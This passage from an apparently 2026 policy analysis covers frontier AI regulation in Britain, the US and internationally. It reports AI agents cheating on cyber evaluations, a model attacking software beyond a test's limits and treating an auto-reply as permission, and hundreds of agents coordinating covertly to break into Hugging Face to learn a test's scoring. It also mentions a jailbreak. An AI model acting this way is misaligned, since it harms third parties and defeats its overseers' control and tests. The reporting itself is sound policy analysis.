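The accident shows that a public body is not automatically a safer tester than a company. AISI made much the same mistake as OpenAI and Anthropic did that summer, and says it was following common practice among evaluators. It also had some warning, because on 21 July, four days before the trouble began, it had published a finding that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. The institute says it had once judged open internet access an acceptable risk and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

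Some of the danger in testing is unavoidable, because a completely safe test, with the filters on and no realistic surroundings, may miss the behaviour that matters. AISI has since tightened its controls on internet access and begun to introduce live monitoring. It ran Zero Energy with the internet off, so December's set-up error could not have hurt anyone outside. Testers will keep making mistakes of that kind, so good isolation matters more than a promise to make fewer.

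The accident also raises the question of who checks AISI's work. AISI, a government body, reported the accident itself and asked METR, a private non-profit, to review what had happened. No British law required either step. If AISI also had the power to punish companies for losing control of their agents, it would have to judge conduct very like its own. The American NIH had a similar conflict in the 1970s, when it promoted the research it supervised.

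In September the institute reported on a simulation, informed by earlier incidents, that checked whether OpenAI's models would attack software outside the limits of a security test. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 percent and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra often asked permission first, got an automatic reply telling it to use its judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval. It still occasionally attacked after the institute clarified the limits in the instructions.

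OpenAI's cyber filters were off, and a model that suspects it is in a simulation may behave differently from one that thinks its targets are real. But it is worrying that the newest of the three models behaved the worst.

### The bill that has not come

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. That July, the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for legislation, repeated the intention more vaguely. No bill followed, and the Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed it to align with the Trump administration.

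On 7 September 2026 the government published an AI policy update that listed no bill on frontier AI. A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

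In a speech on 12 October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". He proposed strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before the House of Lords, to deal with serious AI incidents and near misses. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* quotes a sceptical reply from Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London. She found "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", and pointed out that the duty to report might apply only to the victims of an attack.

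Some members of the Lords wanted to go further. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* describes amendments from Lord Tarassenko to give AISI statutory powers, and one from Lord Birt to create a single regulator for cyber resilience, which the government rejected. The government may have changed its position since the speech. Smith (2026) says in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that later in October it proposed a clause to let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. She criticises the idea, and may describe the powers more broadly than ministers would use them.

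The most detailed demand came on 18 November in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. It identifies ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any power to obtain a model, require incident reports or halt a release. The committee wants a bill in the next session of Parliament and a new regulator that could pause training and delay or prohibit use. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee wants the regulator to be separate from AISI, which would supply the evidence, and wants ministers to decide which risks to accept.

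July's accident is a good argument for that separation. Another is that companies may tell a scientific partner things they would hide from a body that can fine them. The drawback is that the new regulator would need its own technical staff, and AISI already has to compete with the laboratories for the same people.

On 29 November AISI wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* reports that the institute said AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though it was "highly uncertain" about the pace. Burnham told MPs the next day that the world was at a tipping point. He set up a cabinet committee on AI with himself as chair, and promised to pass the cyber bill and to seek an international agreement in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says he asked the companies to be transparent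 and offered them AISI's help with evaluations. It does not mention a frontier AI bill.

### Did the companies change?

Companies fixed problems that AISI found. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits joint testing with the two governments' institutes for stronger safeguards, including those against biological misuse. OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but its account is consistent with the fact that AISI's testers needed longer over time to break through safeguards. Companies also had their own reasons to improve safeguards, so nobody can say how much of the progress is due to AISI.

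A fix of this kind is easy for a company to make and spares it embarrassment. A better test of AISI's influence would be a case where its findings counted against releasing a model at all, and there is no public example of a company holding one back on its advice. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release and published its worrying results afterwards, and OpenAI relied on its own filters and monitoring to prevent the behaviour in public use. That may have been reasonable, but the decision was OpenAI's and AISI could not have overruled it. AISI may have privately persuaded companies to delay or change a release, but much of its advice is confidential, so Parliament and the public cannot check.

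The institute has probably changed the government more than the industry. In 2023 ministers had almost nobody who could check a company's claims about a model, and in 2026 the prime minister could get a warning about self-improving AI from his own staff. In the worked example, though, experts were worth their pay because they helped the state act sooner. Britain has now paid for experts for more than three years, but under the Commons committee's plan a frontier AI law could not reach Parliament before the next session. The cyber bill might impose a duty on developers sooner.

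## Washington from 2023 to 2026, from voluntary promises to a shutdown order

Most companies that train frontier models are American, so the United States can control them more directly than Britain or the European Union can. Until 2026 it relied mainly on the companies' voluntary promises. In June of that year, it used a law meant for exports to force two of the world's most capable models off the market.

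### Promises, closed meetings and an order

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised President Biden to test new models before release, partly with outside experts, to protect the models' parameters from theft, and to share information about risks. The promises covered only models more powerful than any then available. Sixteen companies had signed by July 2024, according to FedScoop's *Apple agrees to White House AI commitments*, but the White House had no way to punish a company that broke its promises.

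Some companies were asking for more than that. OpenAI openly supported licences for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. That autumn Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, invited company heads, researchers, unions and civil-rights groups to nine forums closed to the public. At the first he asked who thought the government should have a role in regulating AI, and everyone raised a hand. A later forum dealt with "doomsday scenarios", so senators heard about long-term risk. In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues published a roadmap that recommended spending $32 billion a year on AI research. It left safety rules to the Senate's committees, and Congress did not pass any.

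On 30 October 2023, Biden issued an executive order that relied on the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, rather than waiting for Congress to pass a new one. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and share the results of their safety tests. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, so the order covered some of the small, specialised models that Newsom later criticised SB 1047 for leaving out.

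Owners of computing clusters that could perform 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report. A cluster of that size running at full speed would reach 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days. The government could therefore learn who was able to train such a model before anyone did.

FedScoop reports that the administration had also hired more than 200 people through an AI recruitment drive by July 2024. By then, the new AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency (NIST), had issued its first technical guidelines for comment.

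### How quickly it came undone

Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, hours after taking office and less than 15 months after it was signed. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule on quarterly reports but had not finalized it. Outside estimates suggest that few models, if any, had passed 10²⁶ operations by then, so the reporting requirement ended at about the time it would have begun to produce information.

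The threshold stayed in use after the order ended. California wrote it into SB 53, and Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, used it in a 2025 bill. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that the bill would have required developers to submit models above the threshold to the Energy Department for testing before release.

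In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), four months after Britain dropped the word "safety" from its own institute's name. He did not need a vote because Congress had never authorised the institute in law (FedScoop, *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*).

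By Collingridge's standard, the great advantage of an executive order is that a president can correct it in an afternoon. But Collingridge wanted officials to change a rule when they saw signs that it was wrong. Trump revoked Biden's order, as his party's platform had promised, before it had produced much evidence either way. He would have needed both houses of Congress to repeal a statute.

### Washington against the states

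With the federal order gone, binding rules on frontier AI were likely to come only from the states, and some members of Congress tried to block those rules. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. Senate rules restrict what such a bill can contain, so the Senate Commerce Committee turned the ban into a condition for receiving federal broadband money, according to *The moratorium fight continues* in the AI policy newsletter Transformer. The full Senate removed the condition 99 to 1. A second attempt, attached to the annual defence bill, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

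That December Trump turned to an executive order. An order cannot cancel a state law, so he used it to direct the Commerce Department to withhold part of a $42.5 billion broadband programme from states whose AI laws the department considered onerous. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected, and by June 2026 the plan had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

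The case for overriding state laws is reasonable. A model is the same product in Utah and New York, and fifty sets of rules on how to build it would mostly add legal work. But the case depends on what replaces the state laws, and the 2025 proposals offered no federal safety rules.

On 4 June 2026, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act in the House. It would have frozen state laws on the development of AI models for three years. In return, the largest developers would have had to publish safety plans and undergo audits by licensed auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought the harm from freezing state laws would outweigh the benefits of the other provisions.

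In July the sponsors introduced the safety provisions separately as the FRONTIER Act. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that this version would override state laws immediately and permanently, even though the private auditors it relied on would take years to establish. In the meantime, neither the states nor a working federal system would have supervised companies. The obvious fix is to delay an override until the federal system works. In November Trahan went further and proposed keeping any state law that protects the public better than the federal one.

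### The order against Fable 5

The Trump administration's attitude to frontier AI changed after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to Bullock, officials who had dismissed the security risks for months now took them seriously. By May the White House was considering a review of new models before release. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) cites a New York Times report that intelligence and cybersecurity officials might run the review, and that industry sources considered CAISI "sidelined".

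On 2 June, Trump signed an order giving the National Security Agency, the Treasury and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency until 1 August to design a framework under which companies could voluntarily show the government their most advanced models. The National Security Agency would use classified tests to decide which models qualified, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. NIST, which houses CAISI, had only an advisory role in designing the framework.

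Ten days later the Commerce Department acted without the framework. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from two new models. These were Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards that made it suitable for the public. The company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

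The government gave its reasons mostly through anonymous officials. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a jailbreak, a way to get round a model's safeguards. Officials feared that attackers could use it to access Mythos's hacking ability. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes an official who told Axios that Fable had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. The administration had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to hold the models back. One official called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that another official blamed the company's response for the loss of trust.

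Anthropic complied and disagreed. In Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company made three main points:

- The order did not describe the danger, and officials had given it only verbal evidence. The jailbreak consisted essentially of asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It had turned up a few minor weaknesses that people already knew about, and other public models could find them without any jailbreak.
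- Government testers, AISI and others had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards before launch, and none had found a universal jailbreak. No company can yet promise perfect resistance, so the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments".
- The government should be able to block unsafe models, but by a transparent process set out in law.

More than 100 cybersecurity leaders supported the technical argument in an open letter.

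According to Gold, in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, the Commerce Department first let Anthropic supply Mythos to selected organisations and then lifted the controls on 30 June. The public got Fable back on 1 July. The Atlantic Council reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organisations.

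Meanwhile the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of partners that the government had approved. OpenAI said it did not think such a process "should become the long-term default".

### Was the order justified?

The government helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, when it could have asked for changes without cutting off any customers. It intervened after Anthropic had made the model available to hundreds of millions of people. The timing was partly bad luck, because someone may find a jailbreak at any time. A short shutdown while experts investigate is a sensible response to a serious report, and officials ended this one within three weeks.

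It is less clear that the report was serious. Bommasani and his co-authors want regulators to ask how much danger a model adds to what people can already do. If GPT-5.5 could find the same weaknesses and stayed on sale, shutting Fable down achieved very little. But Anthropic could judge only the demonstration it had seen. A bypass tried on easy tasks may also work on hard ones, and the officials may have had evidence they could not share. Still, the government was willing to restore Fable so soon that the problem seems to have been manageable.

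The public accounts do not show whether CAISI examined the jailbreak before the order went out. The Commerce Department, which issued the order, could easily have asked it to, since CAISI is part of the department, which already had an agreement to test Anthropic's models. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which wrote the order, mainly controls exports. When Lutnick lifted the controls, he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "over the past two weeks" to analyse and approve Fable, so at least some of the technical work came after the decision. The government depended on a company's knowledge even when it used its strongest power, because Amazon had discovered the jailbreak.

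The choice of legal tool is the hardest part to defend. Export controls normally restrict a product for particular uses, such as building weapons. This order restricted access by nationality, and CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that it did not formally require a general shutdown. It led to one only because Anthropic could not check users' nationality. If the company had been able to, an American criminal could have kept using Fable. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises developers to consider whether they need nationality checks. The same kind of order would be less effective against companies that add them.

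Export-control law also exempts most decisions from the usual requirements for public notice and court review. Officials negotiated Anthropic's terms in private, which gave the next company little basis for planning. The secrecy also made the government's motives harder to judge. In March the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it normally reserves for foreign adversaries. Transformer found it hard to tell whether the June order reflected a fear for safety or a wish to crush a disliked company. The similar request to OpenAI is some evidence against revenge. Published criteria would have protected Anthropic, and would also have protected honest officials from suspicion.

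Transformer concluded that an administration opposed to licensing had created "the worst version" of a licensing system. The Atlantic Council proposes a better system, in which CAISI would review models and the export office could restrict one only after a written finding from CAISI. For an emergency order against a model already in public use, the government would have to find broad, ongoing harm and send that finding to congressional committees within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it.

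The time limit would not have mattered in June, since the order lasted 19 days. The written finding might have made a difference, because someone would have had to write down what Fable could do for an attacker that GPT-5.5 could not. The Atlantic Council acknowledges that companies may tell CAISI less if their disclosures can lead to a ban.

### What the Hugging Face attack changed

In June officials had worried about people misusing a model. Then, between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that developers use to share models and data. Nobody had given the agents Hugging Face as a target.

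METR reported in August, after an investigation, that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to keep isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board the company had not sanctioned. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to find out how the test's scoring worked. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack had ended.

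The first political reaction was mild. Most people treated the incident as a "giant oopsie", as the Los Angeles Times column *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) put it. Two bills appeared in the House on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part. One was the FRONTIER Act, which its sponsors had been preparing since June. The other, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down an AI system, and fine the company $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

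The second bill fits the attack surprisingly badly. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers systems a company offers to others and excludes incidents that happen during structured testing. The attack began in a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act also fit the incident poorly, for related reasons. Their drafters focused mostly on harm from finished products and less on what might get out of a laboratory.

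By September the Senate's leaders were discussing stronger measures. An Anthropic researcher had resigned, warning that AI might kill everyone, and Amodei and other company heads had called for a slower pace. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes talks that included the Republican majority leader, John Thune. Under the measures discussed, developers would have to take reasonable care to prevent harm, a duty much like the one Newsom had vetoed in 2024. The commerce secretary could demand proof that they had done so and send in government auditors. Companies could go to federal court to challenge a decision to block a model, and states would be unable to enforce their own laws on some of the same risks.

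A new House bill responded to July's "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed. The office of Rep. Whitesides says the bill would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can do the research needed to develop their successors.

Eleven bills from the Great American AI Act cleared a House committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). "It is a frustratingly slow process," Obernolte said at a broadband industry conference.

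Anthropic had also learned from June and was circulating its own draft bill, Reuters reported in October in *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The draft would have let a federal judge suspend a model at the Commerce Department's request, but only if the model posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage. It expressly barred any other official from suspending a model. It would also have overridden some state laws, although by the end of November Amodei wanted states to be free to exceed the federal standard.

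### The White House accord

Trump preferred an agreement. On 29 September he and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised four layers of control:

1. Controls that monitor its models during training and use, including for attempts to hack into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
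3. An independent outside auditor who checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company acts on them.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that three of the six signatories had recently disclosed that their models had reached beyond a test environment. These disclosures explain the clause about hacking. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* adds that it sets no penalties, names no supervising agency and gives the auditors no technical standards to apply.

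The accord is more specific about who inside a company must check what than the 2023 promises were, and it covers training as well as release. But its auditors examine whether a company's controls work as the company intended, so a company that intended too little could still pass.

On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Using one term for both makes it harder to debate a ban on superintelligence that doesn't also ban other AI. On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), so the report is due around 1 February 2027.

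The force met the companies on 3 December and they agreed on some dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" for their board committees to meet by then.

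The auditors will therefore start work a month before the deadline for the standards they are supposed to check. This may be harmless if they spend January learning how the company works. Each company also chooses its own auditor, as banks chose their credit-rating agencies, and this is a more lasting weakness.

None of these dates is legally binding, but by February reporters and members of Congress can ask six companies whether they did what they said they would. A court in a negligence case might also treat the accord as evidence of what a careful company does, much as biotechnology firms expected courts to use the NIH guidelines.

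### Three bills compared

Democrats in Congress were not satisfied. In October Senator Adam Schiff of California said there was "too much profit motive, too much of a collective action problem" for self-policing to work (MeriTalk, *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*). He introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, the day of the White House meeting. The same week three members of the House released a draft of the SAFE AI Act, and Trahan was promoting her revised FRONTIER Act. The comparison below relies mainly on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

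| | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Beyer and Jacobs, Democrats; Maloy, Republican | Schiff, Democrat | Trahan, Democrat |
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Who can block | The commerce secretary | A new regulator in the Commerce Department, which must approve each advanced model before release | A new regulator in the Commerce Department, but without binding federal safety standards |
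| Pacing | CAISI may limit the growth of capabilities or of the inputs to development, and require human oversight | No direct limit | No direct limit |
| When it takes effect | Emergency orders almost at once, most other measures after 18 months | Unclear | Unclear |

All three would leave stronger state laws in force, which Hashim and colleagues consider a remarkable change in what is politically acceptable. The July text of the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) also shows California's influence, defining a catastrophic risk with the same casualty and damage figures as California's SB 53.

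The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release, so the act would cover systems like the unreleased model in the Hugging Face attack. Developers would be liable when their models harmed outsiders through behavior nobody intended. Ball's private certificates offer no extra protection for this kind of accident. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Sara Jacobs promises civil penalties and emergency powers for "serious and immediate danger". Celeste Maloy, the Republican sponsor, stresses clear rules and room for Utah to set its own.

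The draft is also the first of these bills to deal with recursive self-improvement. Hashim and colleagues think the power to require human oversight would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The power to limit growth is harder to use. A limit on capabilities needs a measure that still works for the most advanced models, and AISI's hardest tests have not stayed hard for long. Inputs such as computing power are easier to count, but a limit on inputs alone would slow progress without stopping it, because training methods keep getting more efficient.

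CAISI would not have to use either power, and its director answers to the commerce secretary, who answers to the president, so an administration opposed to pacing could leave both unused. A lasting authority created by Congress would be better than an executive order, but its use would still depend on the next election. Amodei's plan would write a 60-day waiting period into the law, which would be harder to adjust if that turned out to be the wrong length.

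### The fear of killing the industry

Opponents worry that hasty legislation could destroy the industry. Trump regards AI as essential to global competition and the stock market, according to AP, and has resisted anything that might hold it back. The MONITOR Act is the strongest reason for this fear, because a company could not sell anything new until the regulator approved it.

The opinion newsletter *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, by Amuse on X, explains how a safety rule could accidentally become a ban. In its example, only three firms are qualified to inspect bridges and each appointment takes nine months, so the shortage of inspectors stops construction. The newsletter concedes that the July FRONTIER Act included some safeguards against this. Only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in recent AI spending would have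 needed continuous assessment by a licensed organisation, and federal auditors would have checked every year whether there were enough assessors.

Whether government testers can keep up with new models depends heavily on staffing, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose five companies each submit a new model every two months, and a team of testers needs four weeks to review each one. That makes 30 reviews a year, of which one team can do 13. Two teams would fall behind by four models a year, and the queue would keep growing. Three teams would keep up comfortably. The third team's pay would be tiny compared with the revenue from a delayed frontier model, so a Congress that wanted both safety and speed would be foolish to save money by not hiring that team.

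Understaffing can also make a law too weak. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that a testing requirement binds only to the extent that CAISI can keep up with new releases. If the law let companies go ahead whenever CAISI missed a deadline, an overworked CAISI would let through models that nobody had examined. The institute adds that, with only about five frontier laboratories, government testers might be faster and more independent than a private testing market built from scratch. This favours the SAFE AI Act's approach.

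CAISI is far from ready for it. The Atlantic Council describes CAISI as underfunded and without a confirmed director. The Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million a year, about ten times CAISI's present budget, but Congress would still have had to appropriate the money separately. Hatheway notes that most people who can evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them. Britain's AISI has hired some of these people, but it took about a year and a half to reach 100 technical staff.

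### A hostile president and a new Congress

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they will hold at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. It also cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice.

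Those majorities are too small to make law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so the Democrats would need four Republican votes. Trump said in September that existing powers were adequate, which suggests he would veto a bill with new rules. If every member voted, Congress would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override him, including as many as 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

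Legislators could attach AI rules to a bill that Trump would find hard to refuse, such as the annual defence bill, the only bill Congress passed over his veto in his first term. He also seems to object less to federal control of AI than to laws about it, since his June order was a stronger intervention than anything Biden attempted. If the White House will restrict models anyway, companies may come to prefer a statute with criteria and a right of appeal, and some Republicans may listen to them.

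The new majority has yet to decide who will write the bill. Hakeem Jeffries, who expects to become speaker in January, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee chairs are lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions. Ted Lieu, a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, wants it passed before the current Congress ends.

Even a law passed quickly might come late. If the SAFE AI Act became law in March 2027, its emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most of its other measures would wait until September 2028. In Wiblin's pessimistic forecast, AI systems will be doing nearly all the work of building their successors by the summer of 2027. States may act sooner. Democrats won six more governorships in November, for a total of 30, and none of the three leading bills would now stop those states from passing stronger laws.

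## Governments talking to each other through summits, scientific panels and a United States-China channel

No bill before Congress would bind laboratories in China, and China's rules do not bind American ones, so each government worries that if it slows its own developers, the other's will gain ground.

Checking on developers is also harder abroad. California can sue OpenAI and demand its records, but no American official can do the same to DeepSeek, a leading developer in Hangzhou, unless Beijing agrees. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, but not whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. An inspector would need to see the machines or their records, and only the host government can grant that access.

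Suppose two countries agree to slow down. Breaking the agreement would bring one of them an advantage worth A, but it would also raise the chance of a disaster by r, and that disaster would cost the country L. The other side has a chance q of catching the violation, and being caught costs S. The country does better by keeping its promise if

$$rL + qS > A.$$

With invented values of 10 for A and 1,000 for L, a government that estimates r at more than 1 percent would keep the agreement even if nobody could check. If it estimates r at 0.4 percent and S is 20, it would keep the agreement only if the other side had at least a 30 percent chance of catching a violation. Scientific reports can change what governments believe about r, and inspections can raise q. Governments have made much more progress on the reports than on the inspections.

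### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Its main diplomatic achievement was getting the United States and China to sign the same declaration, which acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies, without China, agreed that states should help test models before release.

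At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the hosts added innovation and inclusion to the agenda. Ministers promised to work out before the next summit the thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe, for instance if it could evade human oversight. China took part in the ministers' session but did not sign their statement.

France renamed the meeting the AI Action Summit and used it partly to attract investment. President Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the delegates in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. The United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement. Vance objected to heavy regulation, while the British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The thresholds promised in Seoul did not appear.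 Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity.

India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 concentrated on spreading the technology's benefits to poorer countries. The United States signed the summit declaration this time, but its delegation said it totally rejected global governance of AI.

| Summit | Main result | Signatories | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Declaration on the risks of frontier AI, and a plan for a scientific report | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | None among the main participants |
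| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministers' promise to define severe risks, and safety commitments from 16 companies | 27 countries and the EU | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 countries, including China and India | United States, Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Declaration on sharing AI's benefits, with voluntary cooperation on safety | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | No leading AI power |

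The content on catastrophic risk shrank as the number of signatories roughly tripled, partly because most countries do not train frontier models. Their governments reasonably care more about jobs, languages and getting access to AI than about supervising half a dozen foreign companies, so a summit that invites them all will mostly cover those subjects. The change of government in Washington also mattered, since a host that wanted an American signature after January 2025 had to avoid anything that looked like regulation.

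### The companies' promises in Seoul

The most concrete result of the four summits was a set of commitments that companies made in Seoul. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu, promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit. Each would define the level of risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. Four more companies signed later.

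By METR's count in 2025, 12 of the 20 had published such a policy, none of them Chinese. Some were late, including xAI, which had only a draft ready for the Paris summit and finished it that August.

Signing also left companies considerable discretion. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the usual report on its safety tests, and published a short one about three weeks later. That August, 60 British politicians accused the company of breaking its promise to be open about testing. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments. The governments in Seoul had not appointed a body that could decide who was right.

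Still, the promises had a more lasting effect than most summit texts. California and the EU later made the safety framework a legal duty, so a company that ignored it after 2025 risked legal consequences as well as embarrassment. Imposing that duty would probably have been harder if the companies had not already agreed, in front of two dozen governments, that a responsible developer has a safety framework.

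### A report by scientists and a panel chosen by states

The governments at Bletchley also asked Yoshua Bengio to lead what became the International AI Safety Report. Countries and international organisations nominate an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but Bengio and the independent experts who write the report decide its content. They summarise research and make no policy recommendations, so governments with opposite policies can accept the same document. Britain's AISI provides the secretariat.

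This differs from the usual practice in climate science, where government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Bengio's arrangement is faster and gives diplomats less chance to remove an awkward finding, but it also makes the report easier for a government to disown. The United States supported the first full edition in 2025 but, TIME reported, did not back the second.

The 2026 edition defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. It concluded that current systems lacked the abilities this would require but were improving at some of them, such as working for long periods without supervision. It also found that models had become better at telling a test from real use, which makes a reassuring test result less informative. Some of the experts thought loss of control was implausible,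 some thought it was likely, and others gave it a modest probability but thought it deserved attention because the harm would be so great.

The report came out in February, five months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. People regained control of those agents, so the attack does not meet the definition. But an annual report is a slow way to inform governments about systems that change this quickly, and Bengio's team has issued shorter updates between editions since late 2025.

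In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly agreed to set up a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI. Anyone could apply, and more than 2,600 people did. The secretary-general picked 40 people, balancing regions, sexes and disciplines and choosing no more than two from any one nationality or institution. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity. They write a yearly summary of the evidence, in which they are not supposed to tell governments what to do. The panel does not cover military uses of AI.

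In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues considered an international commission that would establish an expert consensus on the risks of advanced AI, but worried that a politically broad membership might prevent one. Research on these risks is young, so members would have less settled science to rely on when their governments disagree. A narrow group of specialists would agree more easily, but countries it left out would have little reason to trust its findings.

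The UN panel's limit of two members per country makes this trade-off quite severe for AI. The United States and China train nearly all frontier models but together hold at most four of the 40 seats. The panel is therefore likely to know less about those models than Bengio's team does, though a minister in Nairobi or Jakarta may trust it more. Bengio sits on both bodies. The UN panel would do well to start from his report and focus on subjects the report covers thinly, such as the effects of AI in poor countries.

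### The Global Dialogue and the Security Council

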